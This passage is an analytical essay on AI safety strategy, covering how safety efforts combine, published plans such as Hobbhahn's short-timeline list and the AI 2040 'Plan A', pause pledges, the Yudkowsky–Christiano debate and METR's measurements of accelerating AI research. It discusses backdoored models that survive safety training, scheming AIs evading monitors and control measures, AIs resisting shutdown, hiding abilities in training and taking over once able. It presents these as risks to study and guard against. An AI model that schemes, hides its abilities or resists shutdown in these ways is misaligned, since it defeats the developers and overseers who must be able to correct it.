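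Experiments provide some evidence that training methods can fail together. Dung and Mai cite work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on models with a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a certain phrase or other signal appears in its instructions. Three standard kinds of safety training, used together, could not reliably remove the backdoor. A developer who counted these as three layers of protection might have had no protection against it.

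Dung and Mai therefore think that research should often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more dependable one that resembles the rest. They would also keep some methods in reserve. If AI systems began to resist being switched off, for instance, developers would benefit greatly from already having a tested way to train systems that don't. But developers cannot combine every technique in one model. Four of the seven techniques fit fairly easily with the way companies train models now. Two others assume that a model learns its abilities and its good behaviour in the same process, and the last would need a new kind of system. Any one company may therefore be able to use fewer protections than a long list of techniques suggests.

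### When every part is needed

Unlike a set of roads, a flood wall needs every section to be strong. If four are strong and the fifth is a heap of sandbags, water will come through the fifth and flood the town.

Suppose safety needs five parts. Four of them each have a 90 per cent chance of being ready in time, while the fifth, which hardly anyone works on, has a 10 per cent chance. If these chances are independent, the chance that all five are ready is under 7 per cent. Making one of the four strong parts certain would raise that to only a little over 7 per cent, while raising the neglected part to 50 per cent would raise it to about 33. With parts like these, which economists call complements, a newcomer does the most good by working on the weakest one. If people choose whatever they are already good at, most of them may end up on the four parts that need them least.

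Michael Dickens finds too much of this structure in company plans. In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, published in June 2026, he calls Google's April 2025 plan the best he knows of from any leading AI company, but lists eight conditions that must all hold for it to work. He doesn't estimate how likely they are. If each had a 90 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance that all eight held would be 43 per cent.

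One of the eight concerns an early AI that helps to align later ones. It is safer than the rest because the plan could still work if developers managed to align that AI, if its misalignment were easy to spot, or if it didn't need to be aligned at all. Shah would dispute how much the plan depends on such an AI, since he denies that having AIs do the alignment research is his company's plan. But the example illustrates what Dickens wants, a "breadth-first" plan whose second action still works if the assumption behind the first is false, and whose third works if both assumptions are false. Such a plan would get much of the benefit of separate efforts without relying on luck.

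Landau-Taylor's history suggests that one effort can damage the others, which is worse than a missing part. In the earlier example, five independent approaches each had a 20 per cent chance of success. A sixth group might start work with a 5 per cent chance of its own, but its publicity could attract investors to AI and shorten the time available, reducing each of the other groups' chances to 15 per cent. The chance that at least one group succeeds would then fall from 67 per cent to 58. The sixth group could cause this harm without being careless or dishonest, and might never find out.

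Landau-Taylor does not prove that this has happened. Somebody might have built these companies anyway, perhaps with fewer people who worried about safety. But anyone who defends separate efforts by comparing them to lottery tickets has to consider the possibility, because the comparison only holds if one effort doesn't affect another's chance of success.

### Which tasks are of which kind

Ways to align a model are mostly substitutes for one another. The failure of amplified oversight may not matter much if research into models' internal workings succeeds. Alarms that detect a misaligned model are also substitutes, provided that developers act on them, because one alarm is enough to show that something is wrong. In both cases it makes sense for groups with different theories to work separately.

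International agreement and technical research are partly substitutes. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes one group that wants countries to slow AI down together and another that tries to make superintelligence go well even if the race continues. The world will need the second group's work if the first group fails, and the second group will have more time if the first succeeds. The post says the two efforts are not opposed, which is true as long as neither undermines the other, for example by persuading a government that it has to win the race.

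The steps in putting a safety method into use are complements, so all of them have to succeed. More research groups improve the odds that somebody finds a method, but every developer capable of building a dangerous system then has to use it or something equally good. If there are four such developers and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all four will is 66 per cent. Adding a fifth developer lowers it to 59 per cent. A treaty has the same weakness, because signatures achieve little without inspections, and inspections achieve little if nobody acts on what they find. The complaint that the field neglects enforcement is therefore serious even if its technical research is going well.

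Most real routes to safety combine both kinds. Suppose that the five independent approaches give a 67 per cent chance of finding a method that works, but that developers have only a 50 per cent chance of accepting its cost. The overall chance is then 34 per cent. Doubling the number of approaches to ten would raise it to about 45 per cent, while keeping the original five and raising the chance of acceptance to 75 per cent would raise it to 50. Dung and Mai's safety tax affects the chance of acceptance, because a company that refuses to pay for safety can defeat every technique at once, however much the techniques differ.

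### Whether anyone fills the gaps

Christiano supports separate approaches, but he doesn't claim that people divide their effort well among them. In agreement 4 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he largely shares Yudkowsky's complaint that researchers tend to end up working on manageable problems. He thought in 2022 that relatively few people were working effectively on the technical problems that matter most for survival.

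Funders could correct some of this. The Future of Life Institute wanted grantmakers to keep bringing in researchers with different backgrounds, and mentioned removing weak proposals and then choosing among the rest by lottery. A lottery would fund some projects that grantmakers would not have picked, which is useful if grantmakers tend to make the same mistakes.

Separate efforts may well rest on the same assumption. In the LessWrong discussion of Landau-Taylor's essay, one commenter described talking to more than five funders about research to enhance human intelligence, and all of them said it didn't matter because timelines were short. This is one person's account, and the funders may be right. But if they are all wrong about timelines, work that would help only in a slower future will have gone unfunded. Some effective altruists draw the opposite conclusion from short timelines, and want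 funders to spread their money across approaches that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

Informal coordination saves people from duplicating work, but it also spreads their mistakes. People who read the same forums and go to the same conferences can come to share a picture of what everyone is doing. *Have we already lost?* (2026), an essay by a member of the AI safety community, begins by explaining "the plan" as its writer understood it in 2024, although the community has no body that could adopt one. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* notes that people choose between its two efforts according to how dangerous they think the race is, and that they tend to be connected to others who agree with them, which makes opinions cluster further. If so, a hundred organisations might amount to only two or three independent bets.

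A breadth-first plan of the kind Dickens wants could reveal this without telling anybody where to work. It would record what each effort assumes, so a funder could see, for instance, that forty projects all depend on models continuing to reason in readable text, and pay for a forty-first that doesn't. That is about as much extra coherence as Ammann's comment allows for, and it would help a lot where the efforts are substitutes. It would help less with complements such as adoption, where whoever has to fill the gap may not want to. A company could refuse to let inspectors in, for example, even if a funder had paid for the design of the inspection system.

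## Plans that have been written, and whether anyone would follow them

Some people have written detailed plans for AI safety that they expect events to overtake. Like supporters of the adaptive approach, they doubt that anyone can foresee every step on the way to superintelligence, but they would still write a plan, look for where it fails, and revise it. Daniel Kokotajlo defended this to 80,000 Hours in July 2026 by citing Eisenhower's saying that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. He expects people to muddle through at best, and thinks their chances of success depend on how many possibilities they have considered beforehand.

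### Hobbhahn's plan for short timelines

In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, posted "What's the short timeline plan?" His median forecast was that by 2027 an AI could replace a top researcher at a leading AI company without any loss of ability. He thought people who expected slower progress should still give this more than about a 10 per cent chance. He wrote that models were becoming so capable that acting without a clear plan was irresponsible.

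He imagined an AI company telling him that it expected to build AGI by 2027 and would carry out his plan if the plan delayed it by no more than three months. He wanted to have the best possible answer ready. He also wanted companies to publish their detailed plans, leaving out secrets, so that governments and academics could find the faults.

Hobbhahn assumed, pessimistically, that nobody would agree to stop racing and that alignment research would produce no major breakthrough, so developers would have to manage with roughly the tools they had. He expected one or a few projects, almost certainly in the United States and under government protection, to keep their best model from the public and use it mainly for safety research. The model might do a century's worth of that research in less than a year. This would work only if the developers stopped anyone from stealing the model, and if the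 first AI that greatly sped up alignment research was not scheming, which means secretly working against them.

He divided his measures into two layers. The first contained those he considered indispensable:

- Developers should keep models reasoning in text that people can read and that reflects the real reasons for what the models do. He thought it would be foolish to give this up if keeping it cost less than about twice as much.
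- Cheap automatic monitors should watch both the reasoning and the actions at all times. He believed nobody had tried very hard to make such monitors work, and wanted every company to give a full team to the job.
- Developers should prepare control measures, which limit the harm a model can do even if it is scheming and its reasoning reveals nothing.
- Researchers should study scheming much more deeply, test models for dangerous abilities, and protect models and research secrets from theft.

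The second layer included improvements to current alignment training, more basic research, greater openness about how companies reason about safety, and a culture in which everyone puts safety first. He thought such a culture might exist today only in armed forces. He compared the whole plan to giving a car brakes without yet considering seatbelts or airbags.

Security is the clearest example of why Hobbhahn wanted a plan early. Some protections take years to build, but a company may see no need for them until its AI is already doing research, when it is too late to start. He also doubted that any company could put every recommended protection in place within two or three years, so someone would have to choose among them.

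Shah thought this plan showed an unwarranted mentality of doom, and he questioned whether every item in the first layer was indispensable. He described a company that kept its model's reasoning readable and monitored it, but had no other form of control. He thought that company's first research AI would very likely not be scheming successfully. Hobbhahn conceded the point, explaining that he had meant leaving out a measure would raise the risk above what he was willing to accept, a level far below certain catastrophe. This correction makes the plan more useful to a company that can manage only half the list, because half is well worth having if each item lowers the risk even when others are missing.

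Another reader asked how anyone could know that a model's written reasoning reflected the real causes of its actions. Hobbhahn agreed that common sense wasn't enough. He suggested experiments, such as altering the logic of the written reasoning to see whether the model's behaviour changed to match.

The most important objection was that the plan left out governments. Hobbhahn had assumed that they would not react in time, and a commenter pointed out that this excluded any work to make the American government more likely to act, or to act well. The commenter found the assumption plausible but thought people should be very uncertain about it. The September 11 attacks had quickly led to the Patriot Act, and ChatGPT had made officials much more interested in AI than many people expected. A plan for the same short timeline could rely mainly on government oversight instead of technical tools. Hobbhahn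 said he would love to see somebody write such a plan.

### Whether surprises call for more planning

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who had spent about two decades in cognitive neuroscience, supported Hobbhahn's call. He argued that when events don't match a plan, this is evidence that people need more planning, not less. In neuroscience he had watched researchers follow local incentives because it was nobody's job to plan for the field as a whole. He thought AI safety had to avoid this if time was short.

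Herd described the field's working plan as studying current AI systems, gaining time through governance and control, and making a real plan when AGI was closer. He considered this perfectly reasonable unless AGI was coming soon. In that case, he thought, AGI would probably resemble today's language models, so people already knew enough to start planning for it.

Herd's argument works if some of the planning remains useful after the surprise. A hospital that rehearses for a train crash will cope better when a stadium roof collapses, because the staff already know who calls in the surgeons and where to put people with minor injuries. Much of Hobbhahn's first layer would also remain useful. Protection against theft, for example, is useful for almost any powerful model. His reliance on readable reasoning is more fragile, and one commenter predicted that models which reason without words would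 eventually outperform those that reason in words. Hobbhahn had allowed for that by including control measures that don't need readable reasoning.

Herd wanted optimists to write plans too. Many people assume that because today's models behave well, current techniques will also work on their successors. Herd called this "a forlorn hope" and expected that anyone who tried to turn it into a plan would find flaws in it. But he said he would love to see a realistic version that succeeded.

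### Planning for different amounts of political will

In "Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk" (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, sets out a different plan for each level of political will. This lets him plan without first guessing what governments will do. Plan A assumes a strong international agreement that allows a slowdown of perhaps ten years. In Plan B, the American government makes its companies' lead a national security priority, and they can use one to three years of it for safety. In Plan C, governments do little, but the leading company is willing to use up a lead of some months. Plan D assumes that the company mostly isn't willing, and that at most a few dozen employees are trying to reduce the risk with whatever resources they can get.

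Hobbhahn's imaginary company, which has three months to spare, falls under Plan C. What is worth doing depends heavily on how much time there is. Redesigning AI so that people can understand it might be an excellent ten-year project, but a small team with a few months would do better to improve its monitors. Greenblatt's plans are contingency plans, and a political event determines which one to follow.

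They leave open whether someone should work within the existing political will or try to create more. This is the choice in *Plan 1 and Plan 2* between stopping the race by international agreement and making superintelligence go well despite the race. The post's author is pessimistic about alignment and favours the first plan. The author also says the second gets far more money, so additional money would do more good in the first, even for people who have more hope for the second. The post gives no figures, and its author doesn't count most AI policy work as an attempt to stop the race. But the reasoning is sound if the imbalance is real and people working on international agreement could use the money well.

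Some readers doubted that the two plans were as compatible as the author believed. One pointed out that people who have given up on stopping the race have a reason to develop AI faster, so that the developers who care most about alignment win. Another listed reasons a sincere person might not support a pause yet. For instance, governments might refuse to consider one until they had seen a frightening demonstration, which would require somebody to build a very capable AI. These disagreements are about what should happen first, which a plan has to settle.

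### What Plan A asks for

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is much like the government plan that Hobbhahn had hoped to see. Greenblatt is one of its six authors. It is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its authors recommend this course, which they call Plan A, but do not predict it. In the story, AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election, and the new president then has five options. Their letters resemble Greenblatt's but mean slightly different things:

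| Plan | Greenblatt's level of political will | The president's option in *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|
| A | A strong international agreement | Make a verified deal with China to slow down |
| B | The American government protects its companies' lead | Slow down a little while trying to hold back Chinese AI |
| C | The leading company will spend its lead on safety | Regulate only as much as the lead over China allows |
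| D | A few concerned employees | Race at full speed |
| S | Not included | Shut AI development down |

Under Plan A the two governments first take control of the supply of AI chips. They tell the few companies that design and make advanced chips to sell only to licensed customers, and trace existing chips through sales records. Nearly all the chips go into data centres that the other country can inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group thinks inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of the chips. During a pause of about six months in 2029, engineers convert existing data centres so they can serve customers but not train new models, and start work on new centres for training.

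AI companies then go back to competing, but they have to publish their research, including how they train and align their models, although customers' conversations stay private. They also have to keep their models below a capability limit, which the two countries raise together. Each government regulates its own companies and can see what the other is allowing. The countries build new data centres where a rival could destroy them without starting a war, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that if the deal collapses, neither side can race ahead with computers built while it was in force.

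The countries pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts. They put huge numbers of these AIs to work on alignment inside closely guarded data centres, while AIs from other companies watch for trouble. If this fails, the pause can continue indefinitely. If it succeeds, the countries give aligned AIs the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while people continue to make policy. Superintelligence comes after this handover.

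Kokotajlo's group gave something like this a 5 to 20 per cent chance, and he told 80,000 Hours that even then there would be roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. Advocating an unlikely plan can still be worthwhile. Suppose the chance of catastrophe without Plan A is 60 per cent (an invented figure). If advocacy raises the chance of Plan A from 10 per cent to 15, the overall risk falls from 55.5 per cent to about 53, which would be a large reduction for a year's work by a small group. The calculation assumes that advocating Plan A does not make some better plan less likely.

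### Objections to Plan A

Many critics reject Plan A's premise, and Zvi Mowshowitz collected their reactions in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he wasn't sure where to begin, because he doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence is probably coming soon, but agrees that anyone who doesn't should oppose Plan A and say so. A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked how people should adapt if progress turned out slower than the plan assumes. The question is fair because the plan includes dates, although its early steps depend on governments having already seen alarming progress.

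Séb Krier, who used to work for the British government, objected to making a big plan in advance. He said that real government strategies keep many options open, while step-by-step plans for something as large as AI and the economy end up resembling central planning. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, Kokotajlo's group answered that the plan has no central planner and would give people ten more years to experiment with AI and ways to regulate it, with the results published so outsiders could learn from them.

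The reply is convincing about AI research, where a slower pace leaves more time for trial and error, but less convincing about the deal itself. Two rival powers would have to set up inspections, a shared limit on capability and a way to destroy each other's data centres, mostly within a year or two and with few chances to practise.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, focuses on what happens when the two countries disagree about whether a project is safe. They can argue and threaten, and then destroy each other's most valuable investments, but the plan has no agreed procedure between those steps. The essay asks whether the countries are supposed to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". One of Plan A's authors replied in the comments that the group had debated how much structure to impose. The author welcomed a better design but thought even their loose arrangement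 was a significant improvement on the present. That may be true, but the gap is serious because most treaties are in dispute for longer than they are in collapse.

Others worry that China would cheat. The group estimates a less than 10 per cent chance that a secret Chinese project could stay hidden and progress fast enough to win, and concludes that China wouldn't find it worth trying. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog replied that China would gain from signing even if the secret project failed, because the deal would slow America down. However, the deal would also slow China's official projects, and in the scenario America keeps its lead in computing power throughout.

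Requiring companies to publish their research could also help the wrong people. In the comments on *AI 2040*, one reader argued that somebody would eventually discover and publish a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, where inspectors of giant data centres would never see it. He wanted governments to restrict the spread of AI research, as they do with nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo was open to stricter rules if there was political will for them, but warned that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Both agree that secrecy slows research, but they disagree about whether outside scrutiny is worth the extra speed that comes with publishing.

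Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but he doubts that it would work as written. He expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers and keep going when they should stop. He wrote that Plan A's best chance was to produce evidence that persuaded world leaders to switch to Plan S, a complete shutdown. Kokotajlo's group takes Plan S seriously but fears that a shutdown would not last.

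### Whether a written plan binds anyone

Hobbhahn imagined a company that had promised to carry out whatever plan he gave it, but a real company can change its mind, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its pledge to pause. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, relies instead on risk reports and published safety goals. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

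Such a condition is there because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to somebody less careful. According to Wiblin on 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's justification for its softer wording was related to Shah's point that the best action keeps changing. The AI Safety Index's reviewers wanted the pledge back, and Transformer, an AI policy publication, headlined its article "The end of voluntary pauses".

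Under the new condition, a company will pause only when it has a significant lead. If two companies with this policy are level, neither will pause, even if both consider their safeguards inadequate and would gladly stop together. In a close race, a promise to pause whenever a named rival does, with inspectors to check that both have stopped, would work better.

Shah told 80,000 Hours that safety commitments have a more general weakness. A rule written in advance can't adapt, so clever people who want to get around it will find a way. A rule too strict to evade, he said, would impose huge burdens that companies won't accept in the current political climate. Wiblin suggested that some promises are surely broad enough to be safe, such as giving outside evaluators the information they need. Shah was more sympathetic to these but thought even they could backfire. For example, some test results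 could help a person build a biological weapon, and an evaluator's computers might be less secure than Google's.

Shah contrasted Anthropic's early promises with Google's first Frontier Safety Framework. Critics had called the framework weak because it never used the word "commit", but he thought it gave the public a more accurate idea of what Google would do. People can plan better around a modest statement that a company keeps than a bold one it later withdraws. Still, a bold written pledge lets outsiders see exactly what a company has given up, as they could when Anthropic withdrew its own.

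Wiblin offered central banks as a model for the outside checks that Shah prefers, describing how they employ experts to monitor commercial banks closely and talk to them all the time. Shah said this was almost exactly what he wanted. He also praised AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by Zach Stein-Perlman, for its attention to detail. He thought companies might compete to do well on such a scorecard if they came to accept it as fair.

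Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something similar in September 2026 in "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that no industry-wide slowdown was necessary.

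The later steps need other people's agreement, and had progressed less by early December. On 29 September six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A few days earlier the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on the technology. On 30 November Anthropic delayed its next training run, although it was no longer bound by a pledge to do so. Amodei's essay may have influenced some of this, but the companies had also had alarming incidents of their own that year, so the essay's influence is hard to judge.

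Governments that sign treaties can still walk away from them. Astral Codex Ten points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and that New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. Plan A is also essentially an arms control deal, as Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it, so Kokotajlo's group doesn't rely on anyone's promise. Inspectors would make cheating hard to hide, the threat to new data centres would make it expensive, and the countries would aim to finish the most important work within about a decade, before the deal had time to collapse.

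### What writing the plans achieved

Kokotajlo's group says that while writing Plan A, it often had ideas that seemed good but turned out to contradict another part of the scenario, so it had to choose between them. A list of separate policies would have hidden these conflicts, because each policy could look sensible by itself. The group recommends that AI companies do the same exercise.

Writing the plans also exposed the assumptions behind the choice of plan. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that becoming convinced countries could make stable deals lasting for decades would give him a strong argument for something much closer to a shutdown. If even a ten-year slowdown meant trusting China not to cheat, he would want to move faster. People who disagree about Plans A and S can now argue about how long such deals last, and historians of arms control could help them.

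His group has also tested its ideas in about a hundred role-playing games, in which players act as governments, companies and AIs. Games that began with an agreement like Plan A went much better on average. But in roughly two of them, the countries limited computing power without being able to see how companies used it. Alignment research made little progress for several years, then a new American government removed the limits and misaligned AIs took over. These failures are a good reason to examine transparency more closely, although players who have absorbed the group's assumptions will tend to produce outcomes that fit them.

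Outside criticism changed the plan as well. In the scenario, America makes the deal with China before seriously regulating its own companies. Kokotajlo now thinks America should regulate at home first, because China would take an offer more seriously from a country that had already accepted some of the burden, and because America would be better protected if a breakthrough came during the negotiations. He suggests, for example, making companies use about 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving only 20 per cent for research.

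Herd thought the responses to Hobbhahn's post included fairly complete plans for controlling AI systems and for understanding their inner workings, but none that got all the way to an aligned AGI. He supported a proposed contest for better plans, which still needed prize money. Hobbhahn found that writing the post helped him decide what mattered most. When he first read Plan A, he thought too many unlikely things had to go right, but he then decided that this was because the problem was really hard, and that Plan A was the best plan available.

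There is much less evidence that these plans have changed what companies or governments do. None of the companies has adopted Hobbhahn's list or Plan A as its own plan, and Kokotajlo expects that what happens will be worse than Plan A. The plans' clearest practical use so far has been to identify technology worth funding. Plan A would be far cheaper with devices that let one country check what another's data centres are doing, and Astral Codex Ten has recommended grants to organisations developing them. Kokotajlo estimates that the first equipment would cost less than ten billion dollars. Without it, inspectors could still visit data centres to make sure the chips were switched off, but then nobody could use those chips to serve customers.

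## Whether there will be time and warning to correct mistakes

Plan A, Hobbhahn's list and Shah's habit of forecasting and adjusting all rely on people noticing mistakes while they can still fix them. So all three depend heavily on how much people can learn from weaker models and how long they will have to use what they learn.

### A field without veterans

In item 37 of *AGI Ruin*, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky describes a familiar cycle in science. An optimistic young researcher takes on a hard problem and ignores the cynical veterans who warn that it is harder than it looks. Then the theory turns out to be wrong, the machine keeps breaking, society is less eager for the invention than its inventor hoped, and the researcher eventually becomes a cynical veteran too. Yudkowsky accepts this cycle when people survive their failures, but if the first major failure of AI kills everyone, no researcher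 will live to learn from it.

AI research began with this kind of optimism, when the field was too new to have experienced researchers who could warn against it. The organisers of a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They thought a carefully selected group could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in a single summer.

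Yudkowsky argues that people who can predict that experience will make them more pessimistic should be more pessimistic now. For example, a homeowner whose builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks, but who knows that kitchens usually take twelve, should plan for twelve before work begins.

This is sensible, but it doesn't settle how pessimistic to be. The kitchen owner knows the usual delay, but nobody knows it for alignment, and a project that takes twice as long as expected may still succeed. In disagreement 12 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano says that Yudkowsky's claims about unrealistic optimism aren't grounded in the history of science or in research experience. He recalls that Yudkowsky wrongly predicted that physicists would be proved wrong about the Higgs boson. One bad prediction about physics is weak evidence about AI, but it does show that veterans'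 cynicism can also be wrong.

### Learning before the critical try

Christiano agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try. In disagreement 1, he objects that Yudkowsky often moves from this to the much stronger claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand.

Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot. They already have small models that display alignment failures, standards for understanding a model's internal workings that they cannot yet meet, and theoretical questions they cannot yet answer. Researchers can test ideas against all of these, and nobody is hurt when an idea fails.

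Christiano worries that nothing forces developers to use these opportunities. If a bridge keeps falling down, its engineers have to fix the design before anyone will drive across it. But companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they could push ahead until it is too late. He concludes that this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but has a much smaller effect on the science. One commenter doubted that companies could ignore alignment for so long, because many commercial uses, such as running a power grid, might depend on it.

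Christiano's charge is slightly unfair, because Yudkowsky does grant that people can learn a good deal from weaker systems. In items 13 to 15 of *AGI Ruin*, he explains why he expects this to be too little. He reasons that if the problem of an AI deliberately deceiving its developers is about average in how early it appears, then roughly half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after it. Researchers could try to produce these later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them accurately, and find solutions that still work outside the laboratory.

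Christiano replies in disagreement 16 that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, everyone dies anyway, and if they succeed, they can then study the problems it hides. The overall chance of success therefore depends little on whether deception hides other problems.

Correcting mistakes as they appear works if the problems arrive one after another with enough time between them. Yudkowsky thinks many could arrive at about the same time, after a sudden gain in ability. His example is human evolution, which shaped people to have as many surviving descendants as possible. People then developed a great deal of technology, including contraception, in a very short time by evolution's standards, and many of the things they wanted stopped leading to more children at about the same time. Christiano sees no reason to expect such a leap in AI, because developers can keep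 training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. He also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities throughout training, since training favours systems that do impressive things over systems that hold back.

The two men disagree mainly about pace. Yudkowsky does not think theory alone would do better than experiment. He has told a reader that the problem is impossibly hard to solve by guessing, even with some safe tries on weaker systems, and that humanity should back off and make people more intelligent before going further.

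### The step to an AI that can take over

As Shah argues, a team that keeps adjusting its methods needs them to carry over only from the last model it could safely study to the first dangerous one, which might be a few months of development later, rather than from today's models to superintelligence.

However, a small increase in ability can bring a large increase in opportunity. A bookkeeper might be honest for ten years while a partner countersigns every payment. When the partner retires, the bookkeeper is no cleverer, but nobody has seen what he does with sole control of the account. Yudkowsky makes the same point in item 14 about an AI that could defeat its creators. The AI may not actually face the choice of whether to do so until it is already dangerous, so its earlier good behaviour may be weak evidence of what it will choose.

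Researchers can stage situations in which a weaker model appears to have a chance to misbehave, but a clever model may recognise the pretence. Yudkowsky expects that training a model to behave well in these situations would produce only narrow fixes that would fail in a superintelligence. Christiano is more hopeful about studying such behaviour in advance, but neither of them can point to a test on a system that really had the chance.

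This objection doesn't refute Shah's comparison, since a complete plan written today would face the same problem across a larger gap. But the comparison shows only that adjusting is better than planning everything now, and the last step could still be too large.

The developers would also have to know when they were about to take that step. Christiano concedes in agreement 2 that there may be no "fire alarm", and that people may not agree an AI is catastrophically risky until such systems already pose a serious danger every year. A company could then train the first model able to take over while believing it was still several models away from that point.

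### How long a warning has to last

Adjusting can work only if a danger is visible for longer than its remedy takes to build. Building the remedy includes every step from convincing people that the danger is real to putting a working safeguard into every model that needs it.

The length of the warning depends on how fast AI improves. As an illustration, suppose that a remedy takes 18 months. A capability that doubles every seven months will grow about sixfold in that time, while one that doubles every four months will grow about 23-fold. Suppose also that a danger first becomes visible when the capability is a tenth of the level at which it could be fatal. The capability then has to double about 3.3 times (the base-2 logarithm of ten) before time runs out:

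| Doubling time | Growth during an 18-month remedy | Length of the warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | About 6-fold | About 23 months | 5 months to spare |
| 4 months | About 23-fold | About 13 months | Nearly 5 months too late |
| 89 days | About 71-fold | Just under 10 months | More than 8 months too late |

A safety team with the same skill and the same remedy succeeds in the first row and fails in the other two. Real dangers are more complicated, because an AI has many abilities that grow at different rates, and nobody knows whether a danger will become visible at a tenth of the fatal level, at half of it, or not at all.

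Developers can make up a shortfall by pausing or by building the remedy faster. A pause lengthens the warning by the length of the pause if everyone capable of building the dangerous system takes part. In the second row, a six-week pause would close less than a third of the gap. Christiano expects AI to speed up alignment research as well as the work of making AI more capable, and he thinks this will start in a small way well before AI doubles the pace of research. If AI cut the time needed to build the remedy from 18 months to nine, the team in the second row would finish with four months to spare. But some parts of a remedy would be hard to speed up. An AI might write a new monitoring program overnight, but it can't make a legislature meet sooner or show in one afternoon how a model behaves over six months.

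Christiano himself says, in agreement 8, that the time between AI having a large impact on the world and AI transforming it beyond recognition is more likely to be years than decades, with a real chance that it is months.

### How fast AI is improving

The doubling times in the table are close to published estimates. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50 per cent of the time. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months over 2019–2025, but every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's "How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?" (May 2026) estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling about every four months.

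In December 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's latest model, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. At an 80 per cent success rate the horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR also thought the top of its estimated range, more than 20 hours, was probably noise from too little test data. By May 2026 it considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the best-known measure of AI progress was no longer reliable for the strongest models.

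The success rate that matters depends on the danger. A company that wants to replace an accountant needs a system that almost always gets the accounts right. But an AI that breaks into a network only one time in ten has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, and developers often run many copies at once.

The newest evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 times or three times. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests had been rising 1.9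 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused this. It attributed most of the present acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate as about 80 per cent, again with a lot of uncertainty. People still directed the work, and AI mainly assisted them. Staff who used the company's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

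METR may have overestimated the acceleration. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, on which AI may be improving unusually fast, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But progress could accelerate further as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no significant shortage of computing power, data or new ideas that would prevent this in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation.

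Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, he defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

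If Anthropic would have taken 18 months to develop some dangerous ability at its old pace, it might now take nine. Safety research may have sped up too, but METR did not measure that, and the hardest questions in alignment are still poorly specified. A company could therefore lose half its warning time without finding remedies twice as fast.

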